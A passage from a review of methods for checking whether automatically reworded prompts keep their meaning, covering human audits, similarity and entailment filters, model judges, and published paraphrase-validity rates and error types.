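The audit arithmetic also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, finding none in a sample of 50 pairs is compatible with an error rate as high as 11.6%, instead of 5.8%. Reviewers may well miss errors when nearly every pair is fine, because it's natural to start skimming after 40 good paraphrases.

Researchers can estimate how often reviewers notice errors by planting some and reporting how many the reviewers catch. Catching all ten planted errors shows only that a reviewer notices at least 74% of similar errors, at 95% confidence. Catching 20 out of 20 raises that lower bound to 86%. The planted errors have to be as subtle as the real ones, such as a missing "only".

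Reviewers who know the intended meaning can also miss an error. Someone who has just read "Summarise the passage in one sentence without giving any numbers" may not notice that the paraphrase leaves out the restriction on numbers. Reviewers may also have information that the model lacks. Kim and colleagues gave theirs a list of every object in the household, which makes it easier to work out that a "cackleberry" must be the egg. The agent starts without this list and discovers objects as it explores. One remedy is to show a reviewer only the paraphrase, ask for a list of everything it requires, and compare this with a list that someone else made from the original.

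Researchers can also ask people to carry out both instructions. Subasic and colleagues hired ten freelance annotators to score 650 items using the reworded judging prompts, with at least three people scoring each item. No annotator scored the same item twice in a row under different wordings. Agreement was 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, twice the models' average of 0.40. This is better evidence than a rating of equivalence because people can call two prompts equivalent and still apply them differently. Subasic and colleagues cite an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines for an annotation task lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators had confirmed that the task was the same.

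The comparison with models may be biased in people's favor, however. Subasic and colleagues label one group of prompts as the one for the user study, and its five versions all ask how much of a reference answer's information a response conveys. If the annotators used only those prompts, their agreement is weak evidence of how well people would agree on the group whose criteria for a good answer vary between versions. The scores also mix differences between people with differences between wordings. To separate them, the researchers would need to know how well the same annotators agree when the wording stays fixed.

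Reviewers can't detect some errors if they don't share the dialect of the people who will use the prompt. In "List the proposals that the committee tabled", "tabled" means "put forward for discussion" to a British reader and "postponed" to an American. A British reviewer might approve the paraphrase "List the proposals that the committee put forward", while an American would reject it. Specialist terms cause similar problems. "List the significant results" and "List the important results" may look equivalent to a general reader, but in a statistics paper a significant result can be unimportant.

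Researchers can recruit reviewers who know the field, or tell reviewers which terms matter. For the science benchmark, Kim and colleagues listed the properties that paraphrases had to preserve, including melting point, electrical conductivity, and any temperature threshold with its unit. A reviewer with that list can reject a paraphrase that replaces "melting point" with "boiling point" without knowing much physics.

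## What do automatic equivalence checks catch and miss?

Few studies can afford to have people read thousands of paraphrases, so researchers use programs to reject the bad ones. Consider how such a program might handle this constructed pair:

- Original: "Write a post on sleep with at least 400 words."
- Rewording: "Write a post on sleep with about 400 words."

A 900-word post satisfies only the original and a 390-word post satisfies only the rewording, so a good check should reject the pair.

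### Similarity scores

One common check turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how alike the two lists are. The embedding comes from a neural network trained to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. If $u$ and $v$ are the two embeddings, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}.$$

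The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The program accepts a paraphrase if its similarity to the original instruction is above a threshold.

Researchers usually choose the threshold by comparing the program's decisions with human judgments. *Precision* ($P$) is the share of accepted paraphrases that people consider valid, and *recall* ($R$) is the share of valid paraphrases that the program accepts. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. Zinkovich and colleagues labelled 310 pairs of image queries by hand and tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. Thresholds of 0.8 and 0.825 tied for the best F1, at 0.749, and they chose 0.825 because its precision was slightly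 higher (0.671 against 0.655). They chose and tested the threshold on the same pairs, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones. A threshold doesn't carry over to a different embedding model, which may give the same pair a different score.

An embedding represents the sentence as a whole, so replacing one important word may barely change the embedding. Alkaeed and colleagues warn that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may get a high similarity score. The same could easily happen with the two requests for a post on sleep, since they share a topic, a task and a number.

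BERTScore compares sentences word by word. It gives each word its own embedding, which depends on the surrounding words, and matches it with the most similar word in the other sentence. For an original with word embeddings $x_i$ and a rewording with word embeddings $y_j$, it computes

$$R=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(x_i,y_j),\qquad P=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_j \max_i \cos(x_i,y_j),$$

and combines the two as an F1 score. Eight of the ten words in the original request also appear in the rewording, so "at least" has little influence on the average.

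In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared several similarity measures with human judgments. Changing the threshold made little difference to agreement with people for BERTScore or for ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings separated good paraphrases from bad ones more clearly, and the researchers set its threshold at 0.75.

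### Entailment in both directions

Models trained for natural language inference take two sentences and estimate the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To test for equivalence, a researcher runs the model in both directions. Alkaeed and colleagues accept a reworded medical question $p'$ of an original $p$ only if

$$e(p\to p')\ge 0.85 \quad\text{and}\quad e(p'\to p)\ge 0.85,$$

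where $e$ is the probability of entailment. The probability of contradiction must also be below a limit in each direction, and at least two of three models have to accept the pair.

Testing whether the rewording entails the original catches a dropped requirement, and testing whether the original entails the rewording catches an added one. With the posts on sleep, neither version entails the other, so a model that reasons correctly will reject the pair, as long as the researcher first restates each instruction as a claim, such as "The post has at least 400 words". The medical questions suit this check better than most instructions do because they consist largely of statements about a patient.

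The check passed 1,776 of 2,000 reworded questions. A clinician read all 1,776 and rejected 15 (0.8%), which suggests that few bad paraphrases got through, although this depends on one person's reading. The clinician didn't review the other 224, so the number of good paraphrases the check rejected is unknown. Alkaeed and colleagues chose the 0.85 threshold partly by looking at which paraphrases two model judges accepted, so the same judges' later approval of nearly all the paraphrases that passed was not fully independent evidence.

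### Programs that compare numbers, answers and constraints

A program can check some requirements exactly. After a model reworded a mathematics problem, Liu and colleagues had a program extract the numbers from both versions, counting repeats, and had the model try again if the two collections differed. This check reliably catches a missing or altered number, but it would accept the pair about sleep, because each version contains 400 once. It would also reject a harmless change from "400 words" to "four hundred words".

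Comparing constraints works better for this pair. IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose constraints a program can verify, stores a word limit as a relation and a number. "At least 400 words" becomes "at least" and 400, while the rewording would become "around" and 400. A program can easily detect the different relations, but a person or a model must first extract the constraint from the wording and could misread it.

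For questions with a few possible labels, a program can compare the correct answers to each wording. If the researcher writes down those answers for a handful of responses, the program will flag a reversed question, such as the template in the withdrawn version of JudgeSense, because every YES for one wording is paired with a NO for the other.

A strong model can supply the answers when there are no reference answers. Liu and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash solve each problem and its paraphrase, and its two answers matched in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the language and the set of problems. A mismatch may mean that the paraphrase changed the problem or that the model made an arithmetic mistake. Gemini also wrote the paraphrases, so it may have misinterpreted both versions in the same way. This check can't be used to select paraphrases for an experiment on wording sensitivity, because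 removing every paraphrase that changed a model's answer would remove the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

### Model judges

A model judge can consider the whole request at once. *Same Question, Different Answers* instructs its judge to check whether two questions are interchangeable, carry the same assumptions, and "can be both answered the same way". A judge that applies these criteria carefully should notice the difference between "at least" and "about", but in practice judges often accept paraphrases that are not equivalent.

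Zinkovich and colleagues tested two judges on their 310 labelled pairs. They gave each judge either a yes-or-no prompt or a rubric with ten examples and a five-point scale, where only a 5 counted as acceptance. They also tried adding two filters, the similarity threshold of 0.825 and a rule that the rewording must keep the original's capitalisation and final punctuation.

| Judge and prompt | Precision / recall, judge alone | Precision / recall, with filters |
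|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, simple | 0.480 / 0.964 | 0.623 / 0.865 |
| Qwen3-32B, rubric | 0.530 / 0.946 | 0.671 / 0.847 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, simple | 0.634 / 0.640 | 0.798 / 0.604 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, rubric | 0.552 / 0.712 | 0.726 / 0.622 |

These figures imply that people accepted 111 of the 310 pairs. Qwen with the rubric accepted 198, including 93 that people had rejected. Some of those 93 were riddles, like the one that described a sauce without naming it. The filters removed 47 of the 93 bad pairs, along with 11 good ones. A third of the remaining pairs were invalid.

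The judges would probably do better on ordinary paraphrases, because Zinkovich and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases. A model judge had already given 210 of the pairs its top score, and in 60 the rewording was more than twice as long as the original. Some pairs also failed only because of a capital letter or a full stop.

Most of the rewordings came from methods that search for wordings that make an image model fail. A rewording can easily do this by changing the request, so these searches tend to collect bad paraphrases along with wordings that expose real weaknesses in the model. Researchers who look for the worst-performing wording therefore need a stricter equivalence check than those who sample rewordings at random.

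A judge may also overlook the same changes in meaning as the model that wrote the paraphrases, especially if they are the same model. Qwen3-32B wrote some of the rewordings in this test, and with the simple prompt it was less precise than Nemotron, which wrote none. But Nemotron also rejected over a third of the valid pairs, and with the rubric the two judges had nearly the same precision, so these results are weak evidence for shared errors. A better test would compare each judge's errors on its own paraphrases with its errors on another model's.

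*Same Question, Different Answers* uses GPT-4.1-mini to write and judge paraphrases, then checks entailment in both directions. Five annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs, and their verdicts matched the automatic ones on 98.0% of questions about common misconceptions and 92.4% of school mathematics problems.

Agreement of 92.4% with people may not be enough when each problem has many paraphrases. The mathematics problems have 8.44 on average, so if 7.6% of paraphrases were wrong, independently of one another, about half the problems would have at least one bad paraphrase. That would undermine a measure that requires a correct answer to every wording, although a majority vote across wordings can tolerate it. Requiring a second judge to agree raised agreement with people to about 97.7%.

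### Letting the judge see the scoring code

Dong and colleagues built IFEval++, which extends IFEval with reworded and altered versions of each prompt. They gave their judge, GPT-5-mini, the code that would score the responses. The judge checks that a prompt is clear, that the code can score it, that the code's settings match the wording, and that the constraints don't conflict. If a rewording asked for "about 400 words" while the setting still required at least 400, the judge could detect the mismatch by comparing the two.

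A judge that sees the scoring code can also catch faults that a comparison of two wordings would miss. One original IFEval prompt asked for the letter "o" at least six times, while its scoring settings required fewer than six. A faithful paraphrase would keep this mismatch, and a judge that saw only the two wordings would correctly call them equivalent. But none of the judge's four criteria requires the paraphrase to keep the original topic, so the judge could approve a different task that the same code scores correctly.

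To test the judge, Dong and colleagues told a model to plant errors in new prompts. The judge caught 898 of 900 planted errors while they were refining its instructions, and then 2,997 of another 3,000. Catching natural errors at this rate would make it extremely reliable, but there are several reasons to think that planted errors are easier:

- A model told to add an error will probably add one that it recognises as an error. Natural errors are often the ones that the writer failed to notice.
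- Dong and colleagues adjusted the judge's instructions using the first 900 cases. The other 3,000 were new, but they were also deliberate errors.
- Every case was meant to be flawed, so a judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Deliberate errors sometimes fail to change a prompt's meaning, as about 10% of Liu and colleagues' number changes did. If any of the 3,000 errors left the meaning unchanged, a perfect judge would have accepted those prompts. The 99.9% catch rate therefore suggests that the errors were obvious or that the judge rejected prompts readily.

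Dong and colleagues also ran the judge on the 541 original IFEval prompts before making corrections, and report a precision of 90.0%. That probably means it passed about 487 and flagged about 54. They found that many of the flagged prompts were flawed or ambiguous, so the judge can find natural errors and doesn't flag everything. They don't report how many flawed prompts it passed.

That missing figure matters a lot in practice. If 50 of 1,000 paraphrases have natural errors, a judge that catches 99.9% of them will leave almost none, while one that catches half will leave 25. Researchers could estimate the judge's catch rate more realistically by testing it on errors that human reviewers found in other sets of paraphrases, such as a missing "only" or an "and" that became "or".

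### Do the checks work equally well for every kind of rewording?

AUGMENT, a framework by Chataigner and colleagues, applies different checks to five kinds of rewording. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 had to change only a sentence's prepositions, replace words with synonyms, switch between active and passive voice, make the sentence more formal, or rewrite it in African American English. The sentences came from BBQ, a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when they answer questions. They are input items rather than instructions, but the same kinds of rewording can be applied to a template.

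People assessed 4,452 paraphrases on three criteria: whether the model made the requested kind of change, whether the meaning stayed the same, and whether the result sounded natural. Two annotators judged each paraphrase and a third broke ties. The automatic filter then tried to reproduce their verdicts with three tests:

- The cosine similarity had to be above 0.75.
- A language model must not find the paraphrase much more surprising than the original. The limit on this measure, called perplexity, was 2.5 times the original's value, or 2 times for formal style.
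- A separate program checked for the requested change, for example by looking for a passive verb or confirming that only prepositions had changed.

In the table, the paired figures are for GPT-4o and DeepSeek, and a paraphrase is valid if it met all three human criteria.

| Kind of rewording | Annotators' kappa | Valid before filtering (%) | Filter precision (%) | Filter recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
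| Prepositions | 0.76 / 0.92 | 82.2 / 65.0 | 88.7 | 90.7 |
| Synonyms | 0.23 / 0.16 | 76.7 / 62.3 | 66.6 | 90.6 |
| Voice change | 0.51 / 0.33 | 33.4 / 38.5 | 42.6 | 72.4 |
| Formal style | 0.79 / 0.75 | 92.1 / 88.7 | 92.6 | 90.0 |
| African American English | 0.45 / 0.59 | 71.9 / 75.8 | 82.7 | 76.5 |

The filter's precision is easy to misread without knowing what share of the paraphrases was valid before filtering. Precision was highest for formal style, at 92.6%, but about 90% of those paraphrases were already valid, so accepting all of them would have done nearly as well. The filter helped most with prepositions, raising the valid share from about 70% to 89%. With synonyms, it did no better than accepting everything.

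In most of the failures that annotators found, the model had not made the requested change properly, for example because it also replaced other words. Changes in meaning accounted for only 31% of GPT-4o's voice-change failures and 17% of DeepSeek's, so the 42.6% precision for voice change doesn't mean that the other 57.4% changed the meaning. Kappa was low for synonyms, and the annotators often disagreed about whether a sentence sounded natural, so some of the filter's apparent mistakes may be matters of taste.

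The filter wrongly accepted a change from "The family with young kids" to "The family for young kids", although the new preposition changes the meaning. It also wrongly rejected a change from an argument "getting really heated" to a dispute "turning quite fiery" because the perplexity was too high, even though annotators accepted the change.

The perplexity test did the most harm to paraphrases in African American English. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that GPT-Neo, the model used for the test, may be biased against features of the dialect. A researcher who uses such a test to remove unnatural sentences could also remove sentences that are natural to some speakers. None of the three annotators had formal expertise in the dialect, so their judgments are a weaker standard for these paraphrases.

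### How averages can hide opposite effects

Chataigner and colleagues used the filtered paraphrases to test nine models on BBQ and on eight subjects from MMLU. They compared the five kinds of rewording with free paraphrases, which the generators wrote without instructions about what to change. On BBQ, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B was on average only 0.12% lower with the five kinds of rewording than with the original wording. But it rose by 1.92% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms, and both changes were statistically significant. The average therefore understates how much individual kinds of rewording affected accuracy.

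An average can also hide differences between topics. Changing the voice lowered Gemma3-12B's accuracy by 7.34% on BBQ questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation. Free paraphrases changed it by −3.49% and +0.22%, respectively.

The results on MMLU look even more dramatic, but they are much weaker evidence of different effects than the results on BBQ. Gemma3-12B lost nearly 12% on abstract algebra when the voice changed and gained 5.56% on econometrics with synonyms. But only two of the 45 combinations of model and rewording had a statistically significant effect on overall MMLU accuracy, about as many as chance alone would produce at the 5% level. On BBQ, 16 of the 45 were significant.

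The filter's quality also affects these results. For each item, the researchers used the first paraphrase that passed the filter, or the original if none did. Keeping the original makes the effect of rewording look smaller, while accepting a bad paraphrase may make it look larger. Many of the voice changes that passed were probably invalid, so bad paraphrases could account for part of the 7.34% drop. The effect of formal style on Llama-3-8B is more trustworthy because nearly all the formal paraphrases were valid.

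### Why a strict threshold can weaken the test

Raising the similarity threshold favours paraphrases that stay close to the original. For example, a researcher might have 60 paraphrases with small edits, three of them defective, and 40 thorough rewrites, four of them defective. A strict threshold might keep all the small edits but only ten of the rewrites, one of them defective. The error rate would fall only from 7% to 5.7%, while the share of thorough rewrites would fall from 40% to 14%. A model that handles small edits well but struggles with new sentence structures will then look more stable than it is.

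The three small errors pass the check because a single changed word, such as "most" for "least", leaves the similarity high. A good rewrite can also score poorly. AUGMENT's filter rejected a formal rewrite of a story about a job interview because its similarity was below 0.75, although the annotators considered it valid. Zinkovich and colleagues found that one coordinate of the embedding model SONAR tracked sentence length almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.956. They warn that two texts with similar meanings may therefore look less alike if one is longer.

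The size of an edit doesn't reliably predict whether a paraphrase is valid. When changing prepositions, DeepSeek edited about twice as much of each sentence as GPT-4o, and fewer of its paraphrases were valid. When paraphrasing into African American English, DeepSeek edited four times as much as GPT-4o, and slightly more of its paraphrases were valid. When substituting synonyms, the two models edited the same amount, but GPT-4o's paraphrases were valid much more often.

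*Same Question, Different Answers* uses a separate rule to reject near-copies. It divides the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text and rejects a paraphrase if the result is 0.8 or more. The original request for a post on sleep shares eight words with its nine-word rewording, which gives 0.89. The rule therefore rejects the pair, but only because the wording is too similar. "Compose an article about sleep that runs to about 400 words" contains the same error but passes, because its overlap with the original is only 0.3.

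A limit on overlap can increase variety, but preserving the meaning requires a different check. For instructions, a person or a model judge could compare each paraphrase with a list of requirements. The researcher can then use similarity scores to sort the valid paraphrases into close and distant rewordings, and report the results for each group.

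## How often do automated paraphrases change the meaning?

In published studies, the share of automated paraphrases that keep the original meaning ranges from 3% to 99%. The lowest rates come from older programs that swapped single words, and the highest come from paraphrases that had already passed a filter. People usually accept between 80% and 98% of the paraphrases that language models write, but two 2026 studies of instructions found rates of about 60% and 68%.

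### Paraphrases trained to cause errors

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to reword factual questions so that another model would answer them wrongly. A paraphrase earned no reward if the judge model, DeepSeek-V3, classified it as changing the question. In the second stage of training, it also earned no reward if the other model still answered correctly. The prompt suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, so these rewordings are harder than those most users would write.

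To see whether people agreed with the judge, Yu and colleagues took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with five paraphrases of each. At least three graduate students compared each paraphrase with its original, and by majority vote they accepted 83% of the 500 pairs. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% across all 790 questions, and two other model judges accepted 83.7% and 85.8%. DeepSeek-V3 was the most lenient of the four, as you would expect if the paraphrasing model had learned to make changes in meaning that DeepSeek-V3 misses, but the differences are small.

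The 85 rejected paraphrases came from many different questions. At least one of the five paraphrases was valid for 98 of the 100 questions, and most of the five were valid for 96, so at least 38 questions had a rejected paraphrase.

The gap between the judge and the students affects the main results, because Yu and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure whenever the judge accepted the paraphrase. If the judge wrongly accepted 4.5% of all paraphrases, these could account for up to about 70% of GPT-5's error rate on this test, which was 6.2%. They would explain little of the seven other models' error rates, which ranged from 42% to 55%. Part of the gap may be due to chance, since the students saw only a sample of the questions.

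### Altered numbers, hints and unfinished sentences

In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models work through steps that they don't write down. One of their measures is how often a model gives the same answer to a reworded question, so they audited all 400 of their paraphrases. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that they also tested, had written two for each of 200 questions.

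A program compared the numbers in each paraphrase with those in the original. The numbers differed in 13 cases (3.25%), but Singh and colleagues considered the quantities equivalent in all 13. For example, "a decade" became "10 years". One of these judgments is doubtful, because "triple digits" became "above 99", which also includes 1,000.

Six of the 400 paraphrases (1.5%) stopped mid-sentence. The generator had a limit on output length, and all six came from the 100 paraphrases of school mathematics problems, which were the longest questions. The rate for those problems was therefore 6%.

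Some paraphrases also solved part of the problem. In one original, somebody with five pen pals stopped writing to two of them, and the paraphrase referred to "the remaining 3". Singh and colleagues don't count these hints, so their audit shows that the model rarely changed a quantity, but not how often it preserved the meaning. For 138 of the 200 questions, both attempts produced the same text, so the sample had only 262 different paraphrases.

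### Instructions with several requirements

Each extra requirement gives a paraphrase another chance to go wrong. If a model loses or alters any given requirement 1% of the time, independently of the others, its paraphrases of an instruction with ten requirements will be faulty

$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 9.6\%$$

of the time.

*Stabilizing Instruction Supervision for Instruct-TTS via Controllable Diversification and Drift Filtering* (Geng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates in instructions for systems that read text aloud in a described style. A language model turned labels for attributes such as accent, emotion and speaking style into written instructions. The researchers annotated 800 of them, half from free rewriting and half from a prompt that fixed the speaker's viewpoint and the sentence pattern and required every attribute to appear. They found drift in 40.4% of the free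 rewrites and 15.4% of the constrained ones.

Most of this drift came from the model writing speech instead of describing how to speak. In 18.3% of the free rewrites it wrote a line to be spoken, and in another 12.7% it spoke in character. It changed a required attribute, such as the emotion or accent, in only 9.4% of the free rewrites and 3.8% of the constrained ones. An ordinary paraphrase would probably go wrong less often, because the model here started from labels and had no original sentence to follow.

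*When Protection Overrides Consequences* comes closer to ordinary paraphrasing. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 prompts, with instructions to keep a long list of details, including the living subject, the object, the setting, all numbers and the order of the two options. Of these rewordings, 262 (92%) passed separate checks on meaning, task constraints, natural English and whether the wording had really changed. The other 23 failed at least one check, but not necessarily the one on meaning, so the checks found meaning errors in at most 8%.

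Long texts also make errors harder to notice. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change of modality, frequency or precision in texts on 80 topics and asked four model judges whether the meaning had survived. When Kaliutau rewrote the surrounding prose but kept the altered sentence word for word, the judges' false approval rate rose by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points. Giving the judges a short checklist of the text's commitments reduced false approvals by 24.0 to 76.0 points. Only three of the comparisons met the standards Kaliutau had set in advance for complete data and controls, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but their direction was consistent.

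High acceptance rates from model judges on long texts therefore deserve some suspicion. For example, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 accepted 92% to 98% of paraphrased reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its answer. When a whole trace has been reworded, a judge could easily miss a change in the meaning of one step.

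### Older word-substitution programs

Before language models could reliably reword whole sentences, researchers often tested text classifiers by replacing words with supposed synonyms until the predicted label changed. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four programs that tested BERT, a 2018 language model, this way. Crowd workers saw 100 swaps from each program in context and rated on a seven-point scale whether each one preserved the meaning. Depending on the program, between 3% and 24% of the swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree").

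Most attacks changed several words, and one bad swap is enough to spoil a text. If $v$ is the share of valid swaps and $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that change $i$ words, the share of valid texts is about

$$\sum_i p(i)\,v^i.$$

The best program's swaps were valid 24% of the time, so a text with two swaps has a 5.8% chance of being valid, and one with three has a 1.4% chance. Hauser and colleagues used this method to estimate that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks changed the meaning. Nobody judged the whole texts, and the formula treats swaps in the same text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think the true share of valid texts is lower, because readers tolerate several changes less well than one. It could also be higher if some texts are unusually easy to reword.

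Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause. One of the four programs, PWWS, takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet without checking which sense of the word applies. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, but WordNet also lists "urge" as a synonym for a different sense of the word. Of 26,600 swaps, 20.2% used a synonym for the right sense and 75.4% used one for another sense.

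A program assigned these senses, and a reader might have accepted some of the mismatched synonyms. But the crowd workers in the 2021 study were no more lenient and gave only 13% of PWWS's swaps a score above 5. These older figures explain why researchers became wary of claims about synonyms, but they are weak evidence of how well a current model rewords an instruction.

### Why do the rates differ so much?

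The rates below don't all measure the same thing, and several describe paraphrases that had already passed a filter.

| Study | What was reworded, and by what | Criterion, judge and sample | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizrahi and colleagues, 2024 | Instruction templates; GPT-3.5-Turbo | Coherent and relevant; one annotator; 4,999 | 87% (79–96% by method and benchmark) |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | Household commands | Same object, place, handling and count; three annotators, then the researchers; 328 | 97.3% |
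| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Robot instructions; Claude Opus 5 | Same required actions; one author; 240, already filtered | 67.5% |
| Geng and colleagues, 2026 | Style labels turned into instructions; language model | None of three kinds of drift; the researchers; 800 | 59.6% free, 84.6% constrained |
| *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, 2026 | Prompts with many fixed details; Gemini 3.8 Flash | Meaning, constraints, natural English and real rewording; 285 | 91.9% |
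| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | Factual questions; Hallucination-R1 | Same intent and facts; three or more students; 500 | 83% |
| *Same Question, Different Answers*, 2026 | Test questions; GPT-4.1-mini | Interchangeable; five annotators; about 1,250, already filtered | 92.4–98.0% agreement with the filter |
| Romanou and colleagues, 2026 | Benchmark questions; GPT-4o | Quality of 4 or 5 out of 5; three experts | About 98% of ratings |
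| Alkaeed and colleagues, 2026 | Medical questions; language model | Same meaning; one clinician; 1,776, already filtered | 99.2% |
| Singh and colleagues, 2026 | Test questions; Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Same numbers; a program; 400 | 96.75% |
| Karne, 2026 | Factual statements; Claude Opus 4.6 | Same claim; native speakers; 300 per language | 96.3% English, 96.7% Russian, 75.3% Serbian |
| Chataigner and colleagues, 2025 | Sentences; GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Requested change, same meaning, natural; annotators; 4,452 | 33–92% by kind of change |
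| *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, 2026 | Reasoning traces; language model | Equivalent steps; GPT-5.1; 100 per domain | 92–98% |
| Zinkovich and colleagues, 2025 | Image queries; mostly searches for failures | Same meaning and format; people; 310 difficult cases | 36% |
| Hauser and colleagues, 2021 | Single words; four attack programs | Meaning kept in context; crowd workers; 100 per program | 3–24% |
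| Chiang and Lee, 2022 | Single words; PWWS | Synonym for the right sense; WordNet; 26,600 | 20.2% |

The validity rate, the share of paraphrases that keep the original meaning, can vary by more than 30 percentage points depending on the generator alone. Yu and colleagues gave several models the same prompt and had DeepSeek-V3 judge the results. It found that 64.7% of Qwen2.5-3B's paraphrases kept the meaning, compared with 96.0% for the larger Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored 98.3% and 98.7%, but they often barely changed the question. Only 3% and 5% of their paraphrases counted as highly diverse, compared with 74% for both Qwen2.5 models. A validity rate is hard to interpret without a measure of how much the wording changed, because a program that copied its input would score 100%.

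A program that replaces one word leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, even if the new word doesn't fit. A language model can rewrite the sentence to fit the new word, but it can also make several changes at once, which gives it more chances to make a mistake in a long prompt.

Different criteria probably explain much of the difference between the two studies of commands to agents. Kim and colleagues told their annotators to disregard changes of tone and question form. The author who checked the robot instructions asked whether a robot that followed the original exactly would also have followed the paraphrase exactly. All of the robot paraphrases had already passed a model judge, which accepted 91% to 98% of the candidates.

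That judge had strict instructions too, so the criterion can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also chose the most varied of the accepted paraphrases, which may have been more likely to change the meaning. The author may also have been harsh. In a test of rewordings meant to imitate typing errors, 89 of 250 runs used one that the author had rejected. But the only example printed from this set goes beyond misspelling, turning "pick up the black bowl" into a sentence that begins "what i want is the black bowl".

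Filtering raises the share of remaining paraphrases that keep the original meaning. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports 96.9% to 98.0% agreement between people and its filter on 1,072 pairs. Its pair counts for each of three tests exactly match those in *Same Question, Different Answers*, so the two studies probably share their annotations and aren't independent evidence.

Selecting paraphrases because a model failed on them raises the share that change the meaning. Suppose 50 of 1,000 paraphrases change the meaning, and a model's answer changes on 80% of those but on only 10% of the other 950. That gives 135 changed answers, 40 of them from bad paraphrases. The error rate is therefore 5% in the full set but about 30% among the apparent failures. The word-substitution programs selected paraphrases this way, as did most of the searches behind the 36% rate for image queries.

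### Which errors occur?

*Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) sets four conditions for a legitimate rewrite of a problem. The rewrite must keep the facts and quantities, keep the constraints and the goal, keep the required form of answer, and not reveal anything the solver is supposed to work out. Most of the errors in these studies violate at least one condition.

Two sources give further examples of errors that a reader can easily recognise in isolation. *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows how two older word-swapping programs changed a film review that mentions "a bad high school production of grease". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies how models make claims sound more certain when rewriting them.

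| Kind of error | Example | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped or added requirement | A prompt for grading answers lost accuracy and creativity as criteria and gained clarity | Subasic and colleagues |
| Changed quantity | "triple digits" became "above 99" | Singh and colleagues |
| Changed modality | "may" became "is" | *From 'May' to 'Is'* |
| Reversed polarity | "bad" became "great" | Zhang and colleagues |
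| Changed scope | "word" became "term", which can include phrases | Mizrahi and colleagues |
| Narrowed sense | "fork" became "tine", which is only one part of a fork | Kim and colleagues |
| Wrong sense | "grease", the musical, became "lubrication" | Zhang and colleagues |
| Added hint | The paraphrase stated that 3 pen pals remained | Singh and colleagues |
| Text cut off | Six mathematics problems stopped mid-sentence | Singh and colleagues |
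| Performance instead of rewording | The model wrote a line to be spoken instead of a speaking instruction | Geng and colleagues |

A program could easily catch some of these, such as a missing final full stop, but it can miss others. For example, one candidate paraphrase of a robot instruction changed placing an object to dropping it. Its embedding similarity to the original was 0.93, far above the threshold of 0.55, and only the model judge rejected it.

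Little is known about how common each kind of error is. Li and colleagues recorded no reasons for the 78 rejections, and Geng and colleagues sorted errors into only three groups. The kinds also differ in their effects. A paraphrase that adds a hint can make a model look more accurate or more consistent than it is, while one that leaves the question unfinished can make it look worse.

### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

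Researchers sometimes reword a text repeatedly to get further from the original, and errors can build up as they do. If each rewording keeps the meaning 97% of the time and lost meaning never returns, about 86% of texts keep their original meaning after five rewordings.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* compares texts after one rewrite and after five. A model judge scored whether the source or the rewrite sounded more certain, and in every condition the texts had shifted further towards certainty after five rewrites than after one. An instruction could similarly change from "you may cite a source" to "cite a source".

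Repeated paraphrasing moves text further from the original. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly rephrased 30 news documents under instructions to preserve the full meaning. Similarity to the original fell quickly, and most steeply when three models took turns, especially after 100 rounds. The similarity scores don't distinguish harmless rewording from lost facts, so they don't give an error rate.

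When each paraphrase is generated from the previous one, the text can end up alternating between a few forms, as *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* found short cycles in some of these chains and continued drift in others. A chain can also settle into a cycle after losing part of the instruction. For example, if the first rewording drops "without giving any numbers", the chain can end up alternating between two versions that both lack it. Generating every paraphrase directly from the original instruction prevents later paraphrases from inheriting such errors.

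## When is an apparent task shift an artifact of the paraphrase?

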